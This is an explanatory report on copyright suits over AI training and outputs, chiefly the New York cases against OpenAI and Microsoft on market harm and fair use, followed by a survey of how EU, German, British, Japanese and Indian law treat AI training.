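The book plaintiffs are the Authors Guild and thirteen well-known authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult, Jonathan Franzen and George R.R. Martin, along with companies through which some of them work. OpenAI counts 212 of their books in the case, and the authors' motion covers 194. They hope to represent a class of other authors whose books OpenAI copied, but Kang wrote on November 20 that the court had not yet certified the class.

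Both groups object to seven models that OpenAI released between 2020 and 2024, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. The case does not cover OpenAI's newer models, which write better.

### How often did ChatGPT reproduce the text?

The plaintiffs wanted records of ChatGPT's responses to ordinary users so they could look for direct substitution. In January 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized conversations, Law360 reported. In March, a magistrate judge added 88 million records that predate OpenAI's filter against reciting protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

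OpenAI argued against the authors' claims in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) and against the publishers' claims in a second brief with the same title. The table shows what OpenAI reports about copied text.

| | Books | News |
|---|---|---|
| Matches OpenAI's expert found in 20 million conversations | 14 | 24 |
| Longest match reported from users' conversations | 122 words | 43 words |
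| Prompts the plaintiffs' experts used to force copying | More than 5.3 million | More than 250 million |
| What those prompts produced | At most 1,899 words in a row, from *A Game of Thrones* (0.62% of the book) | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, averaging under 4.4% of each |

The authors' side searched a larger set of 108 million conversations and found 31 matches. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models, so even these tiny rates imply many copies. At the rate OpenAI's expert found, a billion conversations would contain about 700 matches with these books. The shortness of the passages is better evidence for OpenAI than their rarity, because all but two of the fourteen were 32 words or shorter, and a passage that short can't replace a novel. Liu and colleagues recovered far more text from GPT-4o, one of the seven models, but only after fine-tuning it.

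A search for near-verbatim text misses summaries. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT can accurately summarize their books and outline sequels. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes how OpenAI tried to have that claim dismissed and Stein refused. OpenAI now argues that such summaries don't replace the books, since Wikipedia offers similar ones free and Martin's own website links to chapter-by-chapter summaries of his novels. That argument is convincing for long fiction, but a summary of a news article is more likely to be all the reader wanted.

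The publishers say the record is incomplete. In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. Until the court rules on that motion, they are seeking judgment on outputs and retrieval only against Microsoft. But OpenAI has asked Judge Stein to approve its retrieval now.

### Have the newspapers lost readers?

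OpenAI's economist Avi Goldfarb used data on individuals to test whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' sites, and he found no effect. He had too little such data for The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he examined their total traffic and again found no effect. These findings fit the earlier study of American chatbot users, in which the largest sites lost no significant traffic but small ones lost a great deal. His result is therefore more persuasive about the *Times* than about The Intercept.

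OpenAI also points to the publishers' finances. The *Times* passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its revenue has risen substantially since ChatGPT came out, but it could still have had more subscribers without ChatGPT. Ziff Davis's revenue grew 3.5% in 2025, but in August 2026 the company wrote down the value of its health sites by $54.8 million as advertising fell.

OpenAI says the publishers offer no traffic study of their own. Their most useful evidence comes from Microsoft, whose internal records show that people clicked through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches. The size of the difference is not public, and people may ask a chatbot different questions than they type into a search engine. The comparison also covers answers that rely on retrieval, so it can't show that training reduced visits to the publishers'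 sites.

According to PPC Land, the publishers also state in their brief that by June 2025 OpenAI was fetching 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. This shows how little traffic publishers get in return for being crawled, but not how many readers they lost, because a crawler also fetches pages nobody would have visited. The publishers also calculate in the brief that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800. This supports their fear of market dilution, though it doesn't show that readers have switched to such articles.

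OpenAI's best argument on training may be that the articles are old. More than 95% of the *Times* articles in the case appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. Few people would cancel a subscription because a chatbot had learned from decades-old articles. The argument is weaker against a claim for lost licensing revenue, since a newspaper can license a large archive.

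OpenAI defends retrieval by arguing that its browsing feature extracts facts and that the publishers impliedly consented to it. In March 2023, the company announced how sites could block the feature. *Times* employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper waited almost a year to block it. Even if Stein accepts that silence as consent, it would cover only copies made before a publisher objected. The consent argument is also hard to reconcile with his earlier ruling against Ziff Davis that a site's instructions to crawlers are "merely requests", because it would give a site's silence more legal weight than its refusal.

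### Have the authors lost sales?

Another OpenAI economist, Gregory Leonard, found no systematic fall in the sales trend of the authors' books after OpenAI's products launched, and no significant effect on the prices of those he could test. He also compared more than 100 of the books with a control group that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference in sales trends.

The control group is useful for detecting direct substitution, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a book it wasn't trained on. It is a poor test for market dilution, because if AI-written thrillers take readers from all thrillers, the control books lose sales too, and the difference between the groups stays close to zero. Leonard also left out some books because they sold too few copies, but Judge Chhabria thought lesser-known works were the most vulnerable to dilution. The simple before-and-after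 comparison could reveal dilution, but mostly among famous authors, where Chhabria expected little of it.

The authors have no sales analysis to counter Leonard's, and OpenAI says they admitted knowing of no specific lost sales. They reply in Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that OpenAI has the burden of proof and that the Second Circuit let courts infer harm logically in the Internet Archive case. Stein has to follow that decision, but he could distinguish it, as Chhabria did, because it concerned free copies of whole books.

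They rely more on what OpenAI's staff said. Tarun Gogineni, whom the company hired in 2022 to improve its models' writing, called the displacement of authors "acceptable economic disruption". In 2025, while Martin was suing OpenAI, Gogineni tweeted that his "research mission" was for the company's models to complete Martin's fantasy series, *A Song of Ice and Fire*, which still lacks two novels.

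These remarks may help the authors on the first factor. Chhabria left room for a different result if a developer built its model to write competing books, and he saw no sign that Meta had. But one researcher's ambitions are not necessarily the company's purpose, and another tweet about finishing the series concerned GPT-5, which is not in the case. The remarks also don't prove that anyone bought a machine-written fantasy instead of one of Martin's books.

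The authors want a separate ruling on piracy. OpenAI downloaded books from Library Genesis, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the files in 2022. It argues that the downloading was part of a single transformative use and that it could have borrowed the books from libraries instead of buying them. Authors Guild also accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of "trading the books between them as currency", but the evidence for this is almost entirely redacted.

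The authors say they lost licensing revenue. They count more than 120 public deals between AI companies and content owners, and say companies have paid well over $1 billion for books. That sum includes compensation for past training, so Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement may account for most of it. OpenAI replies that negotiating over individual books would cost far more than the value the books add to a model.

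### The study that the authors withdrew

In September the authors cited the July 2026 study of self-published Amazon novels as evidence that AI books were reducing sales of human-written ones. OpenAI and Microsoft asked Stein to exclude it, alleging that the authors' lawyers had secretly funded it. The authors and the study's researchers denied this in sworn declarations. On October 2 the authors told the court they would no longer rely on the study.

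Four days later Stein struck a supplemental report by the class plaintiffs' expert, Michael Lasinski, and barred those plaintiffs from citing the study. PayAuthors notes that the one-paragraph order granted the motion "without opposition". Stein did not rule on the study's methods, its findings or who had paid for it.

OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* nevertheless presents the funding as a fact, then says in the next sentence that the court granted the motion. A reader could easily conclude that Stein had agreed.

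The order matters because Chhabria faulted the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* for having no data on dilution, and the authors have now given up some of the most detailed data available. They still have other studies and market figures, and the order doesn't apply to the publishers.

### The government and 56 other outsiders

The US government took OpenAI's side on training in early September. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) warns that a ruling against OpenAI would weaken national security by giving foreign rivals an advantage. It also argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licenses, and that the fees would go disproportionately to old media companies with large archives.

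That second argument depends on what licenses would cost, but the department takes no position on whether licensing would be financially feasible. It also addresses only training, so it doesn't defend the Library Genesis downloads or ChatGPT's retrieval. Stein may find its reasoning persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

Of the 56 amicus briefs, Kang counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. The plaintiffs' supporters include news and publishing associations, Hollywood unions and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations, civil liberties groups and the image-generation company Midjourney support the defendants. On October 30, according to Rijo, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 favorable filings. These filings included the government's statement and Sag's formally neutral brief.

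### What Stein could decide

Stein considers each side's motion separately, so he could deny all of them. He could also reach different rulings for books and for news, or for each kind of copying.

| Ruling | What it would settle | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Training was fair use | The present plaintiffs' claims over training the seven models | Retrieval, outputs, and the pirated downloads unless Stein treats them as part of training |
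| Training was not fair use | OpenAI's fair use defense for those training copies | Damages, and any dispute over which works OpenAI copied |
| Training was fair use but the pirated downloads were not | The same two issues that Judge Alsup decided in *Bartz* | Damages for the pirated books |
| The outcome depends on disputed facts | Only the legal rules that Stein states along the way | A trial on fair use |

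The need for a trial may depend on how Stein treats market dilution. If he holds that it never counts, the dispute over Leonard's sales figures no longer matters, and he could decide the training claims as a matter of law. Otherwise, a jury may have to decide whether AI books are taking the authors' readers. Some of the publishers' claims would need a jury either way. The *Times* seeks judgment without a trial only on articles that closely match OpenAI's copies. In a close match, at least 80% of the article's three-word sequences appear in OpenAI's copy, and the two texts share a run of 16 words.

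Stein's ruling would not bind other judges, but either side could appeal to the Second Circuit, whose decision would bind every federal trial court in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. If he rules for OpenAI before certifying a class, the ruling would formally bind only the authors already in the case, as in *Kadrey*.

Both defendants have asked for oral argument, but no hearing date was public by late November. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reported in September that Stein was expected to decide in the coming months whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

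## How does the law outside the United States treat harm to the market?

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI in New York need evidence about their markets because market harm is part of the US fair use defense. Most other countries have specific statutory exceptions instead of a general defense like fair use. If a developer copies a work outside those exceptions, the copyright owner can win without showing any lost sales. In these countries, market harm matters mainly when legislatures draft exceptions and courts interpret them.

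### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets countries permit unlicensed copying only "in certain special cases", and only if the copying does not conflict with a "normal exploitation" of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. Lawyers call these conditions the three-step test. The TRIPS agreement of 1994, which members of the World Trade Organization must follow, extended the test to exceptions to a copyright owner's other rights, and EU law includes the same test.

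The second step resembles the fourth fair use factor. A WTO panel interpreted this step in 2000, in a dispute over a US law that let many bars and shops play broadcast music without paying. The panel held that a use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways owners usually earn money from the right and so deprives them of "significant or tangible commercial gains". The panel included markets that were likely to become important, much as the court in *Texaco* counted markets "likely to be developed". It also recognized that the test could become circular, since hardly any exception would survive if every use an owner could charge for counted as normal exploitation. The United States lost on the broader of its two exemptions, which covered most of the country's bars and restaurants.

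A US judge weighs one developer's conduct under the four fair use factors, so a highly transformative purpose can outweigh some market harm. Under the three-step test, an exception that fails any step breaches the treaty, however useful it is. But the test applies mainly to laws rather than to individual copiers. In the WTO case, the US government had to prove that its exemption passed, without any songwriter having to prove a loss.

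Paying authors can help an exception pass the test. The report of the 1967 conference that added the test to the Berne Convention gives photocopying as an example. The law could not allow a very large number of copies, because they would conflict with normal exploitation. A smaller but still considerable number, made inside companies, might be acceptable if the law required fair payment to authors. On that reading, payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice but can't remove a conflict with normal exploitation.

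The test doesn't settle the American argument about market dilution, because a lawyer would still have to explain why competition from non-infringing books is an effect of the copying.

### Opting out in the European Union

The EU adopted two text and data mining exceptions in its 2019 copyright directive, before chatbots were common. The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analyzing digital text and data to generate information (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*). Article 3 covers universities, other research organizations, and institutions such as libraries and museums when they copy for scientific research. Copyright owners can't opt out of it. Article 4 covers everyone else, including commercial developers. It requires lawful access to the works, and it doesn't apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right.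 For works online, the owner should do this in a form that software can read.

Suppose Bartz's publisher attaches a valid reservation to *The Lost Night*, and a company then copies the novel in Germany to train a commercial model. Article 4 would not protect the company. To establish infringement, the owner would have to show the copying, but not any effect on sales. She would win even if sales of the novel had doubled that year, unless another exception applied.

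EU law allows courts to set damages as a lump sum based on at least the royalties the company would have owed for a license. The circularity that troubled American judges doesn't arise, because the court considers the fee only after finding infringement on other grounds.

An owner who doesn't opt out may be unable to recover anything, even if the model's output ruins her sales. The three-step test applies to Article 4 too, so she could argue that the exception must not extend to training that damages her market. According to the law firm William Fry, the Hungarian publisher Like Company argued in its case against Google that economic harm takes training outside the exception. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* makes the related argument that whether chatbot output substitutes for the original is relevant to whether an exception complies with the three-step test, although substitution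 isn't a formal test of infringement.

Opting out can be difficult in practice. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose picture the nonprofit LAION had used in 2021 while building a dataset of images and captions. The picture agency's terms prohibited automated copying, but only in ordinary English. The court held that this was not a machine-readable reservation by the standards of 2021. Software can now interpret such terms easily, so the same wording might work today. A reservation also can't undo training that has already taken place.

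The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. According to the Act's preamble, the policy requirement applies to any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The summary may help a copyright owner discover which collections a developer used, but it doesn't have to list every book.

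In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief partly funded by Meta, Biga (2026) calls the opt-out balanced but says it gives up some of the economic growth that unrestricted mining could bring. He also says that no rule can maximize both access for developers and income for owners. This describes the choice fairly, but the value of an opt-out then depends on whether owners can afford to use it.

### Memorized lyrics in Munich

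On November 11, 2025, the Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, the German music collecting society, against OpenAI. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". ChatGPT had produced recognizable versions of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued that its models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. The court held that if a simple prompt makes a model output the lyrics, its weights contain a copy, even though they store the text only as numbers. It also held that the text and data mining exception didn't cover this copy. The exception allows the copies a developer needs to prepare and carry out an analysis because, in the court's view, those don't affect the author's ability to exploit the work, whereas a model that has memorized the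 lyrics does.

OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for what they prompted ChatGPT to write. The court disagreed, because the requests were simple and the models determined the content. Anthropic is making an argument similar to OpenAI's in a California case about lyrics.

GEMA did not need to prove that anyone had stopped visiting a licensed lyrics site. The court considered how memorization affected authors' interests when it decided how far the exception reached, and once it found that no exception applied, it had no reason to count lost visits. It upheld most of GEMA's claims, including those for an injunction and damages. The judgment was not final when delivered, because OpenAI could appeal to the higher regional court.

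The same Munich court ruled similarly against Suno, an American AI music generator, in July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) lists four kinds of infringement involving six songs: copying in the United States for training, memorization in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and the outputs. Suno had scraped the songs from YouTube by getting around the site's download restrictions. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

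The German court had to apply American law to the copying done in the United States, and it spent 30 pages on fair use. It rejected Suno's fair use defense and found that the copying was infringing. American courts might assess that defense differently, and the German opinion doesn't bind them.

### A singer, some dolphins and Google

*Like Company v. Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company runs free, ad-funded Hungarian websites. In July 2023, one of them reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot to summarize the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a special 25-meter pool and mentioned critics of the plan, neither of which was in the article.

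The company relies on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online uses of their publications, rather than on copyright in the article. A court in Budapest put four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

In his opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, recommended that the judges decline to answer the training questions, according to the court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026). Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the company's articles, and in his view training isn't an "online use" of a press publication anyway. He added, for completeness, that the text and data mining exception generally allows training on protected works. However, according to Cornelißen's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), developers may not take the works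 from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries.

Szpunar considered each part of the three-step test and concluded that it doesn't call for a narrower reading of the exception. He did so even though he accepted that training licenses are already on sale and that free training would reduce income from them, according to Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. Szpunar also wrote that copyright doesn't protect anyone against competition as such. On both points he is closer to Judge Alsup than to the authors suing OpenAI.

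He was more sympathetic to publishers about retrieval. A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question may infringe if it got the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall, or if its answer recognizably reuses the article's form of expression, so closely that the user no longer needs to open the original. Publishers have no monopoly on the facts in an article. The chatbot's provider is responsible if such reuse is inherent in its business model or if the provider hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it.

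The second situation is direct substitution, which a judge can recognize by comparing the two texts. A publisher wouldn't need an experiment on clicks like Agarwal and Sen's, and proof of lost clicks wouldn't help if the answer gave only facts. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably doesn't infringe under this test. The person who asked for it may never have visited the website, but the summary's mistakes, such as the invented pool, don't copy the article's expression.

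Google also argued that publishers who leave articles open to everyone implicitly agree to their reuse, much as OpenAI argues in New York. Szpunar rejected this argument. One of his reasons, as Schrepel points out, was that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a site that blocks them may become less visible in search results.

Schrepel thinks this undermines Szpunar's claim elsewhere in the opinion that the power to block scraping leaves publishers in a strong bargaining position. A small news site may depend on Google for most of its readers, whereas Google can answer from another site. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The criticism about bargaining power is persuasive for publishers that depend on search. It also applies to the opt-out from training if owners can opt out only by blocking a crawler they need.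 It is less persuasive for novelists, because few readers find a thriller by searching for its text.

The judges don't have to follow Szpunar's opinion. AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) says they usually follow such opinions, and that their ruling should come within about six months. If they follow his advice and leave out the training questions, the ruling won't settle whether training needs permission or whether the Munich court was right about memorization.

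### Getty's claim in the United Kingdom

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The case seemed relevant to market harm because both companies supply pictures to people who might otherwise hire a photographer. The High Court never ruled on whether training infringed Getty's copyright, because Getty dropped that claim during the trial in June 2025. Getty had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them.

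The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available in Britain. On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it had not, because the model's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about some images that contained its watermark. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

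The Freelance describes the Munich ruling against Suno as directly contradicting *Getty*. The legal views sound hard to reconcile, but the evidence differed. The Munich judges had evidence that the models reproduced songs and lyrics. In London, Getty accepted that the weights held no copies of its pictures, and argued that copying during the production of the weights was enough for its claim. A British judge shown a model that reproduces a whole song might agree with Munich.

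Market harm played no part in the result of Getty's case. A copyright owner in Britain doesn't have to prove lost sales to establish infringement, and evidence of lost sales would not have helped Getty because the copying happened abroad. Britain's current text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model there without a license would be in a weak position, though it could avoid that risk by training in another country.

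In December 2024 the UK government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out as its preferred option. Only 3% of those who answered the main online questionnaire supported it, while 88% wanted developers to need a license in every case. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and creators had campaigned hard. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, which left the existing law in place.

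### Japan excuses most training

Japan allows more unlicensed training than Britain or the EU. Under Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, anyone may use a work as far as necessary for a purpose other than enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example. It covers both commercial and academic users and gives owners no general right to opt out. But it doesn't apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice" the owner's interests, a phrase taken from the third step of the treaty test.

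Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained the limits in guidance published in 2024. Its clearest example of unreasonable prejudice is a developer copying a database for training without paying, when the owner sells that database for data analysis. The developer would be taking the product the owner sells. Bypassing a site's block on crawlers might also count if there are signs that the site's owner plans to sell such a database.

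The agency doesn't regard large numbers of AI works as unreasonable prejudice if they share only an author's ideas or style. Under this guidance, Bartz could not stop training on *The Lost Night* by showing that AI thrillers might take sales from it. Judge Chhabria, in California, took nearly the opposite view. He would count market dilution as harm, but not the loss of a fee for training.

The exception also doesn't apply if the developer wants the model to reproduce the creative expression in its training data, because enjoyment is then one of the purposes. This could rule out fine-tuning a model on one novelist's books so that it outputs recognizable parts of them. The guidance doesn't bind courts, which could draw the lines elsewhere.

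Japan comes closest to making an owner prove harm. A developer would ordinarily have to show that its use falls within the exception. The owner would then probably have to prove unreasonable prejudice, because the statute puts that condition in a proviso to the exception and the usual Japanese approach to the burden of proof would leave it to her. Evidence that she sells a dataset would help her far more than evidence that her novels sell badly.

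### India's proposal to make developers pay

In December 2025 a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory license that would let developers train on any work they had lawful access to. Owners could not refuse, but developers would pay them royalties once the models made money. The committee suggested setting the royalties as a percentage of a developer's global revenue, at a rate fixed by a government-appointed body. One nonprofit organization would collect the money and distribute it through organizations representing different kinds of creators.

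This was a working paper for public consultation, not a law. Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology industry, dissented and favored a text and data mining exception instead.

As a hypothetical example, if the rate were 1% and a developer earned $10 billion from its models, it would owe $100 million whether book sales had risen, fallen or stayed the same, so authors would not have to prove lost sales. Developers would also not have to find millions of copyright owners before training begins.

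The difficulty is then in setting the rate. The body that sets it would have to decide whether $100 million is too much or too little, and the obvious evidence is how much the works improve the models and how much income authors lose to the models. Someone would also have to decide how to divide the money between, say, a novelist and a blogger. An estimate too uncertain to win a lawsuit may still be good enough for setting a rate, because the body can revise the rate as better evidence arrives.

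Owners would lose the right to refuse, including authors who object to training at any price. Losing that right also makes the proposal vulnerable under the three-step test. By the reasoning of the 1967 report, payment resolves the objection about unreasonable prejudice, but the scheme would still fail if training on this scale conflicts with normal exploitation of the works. The argument that it does conflict grows stronger as the market for voluntary training licenses develops.

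European law currently gives more weight to the right to refuse. In a separate case about a Belgian law, Szpunar advised on November 19, 2026 that a country may supervise payment talks between press publishers and online services, and may order the services to disclose information needed to set a price. But the country must leave publishers free to refuse or to charge nothing, and it cannot force either side into a contract, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press release No 168/26* (2026). An Indian-style license for press articles would be hard to reconcile with that advice. The EU could still create one by changing the directive, and Szpunar wrote in the Google case that a tariff may work better than individual licenses where those are expensive to negotiate.
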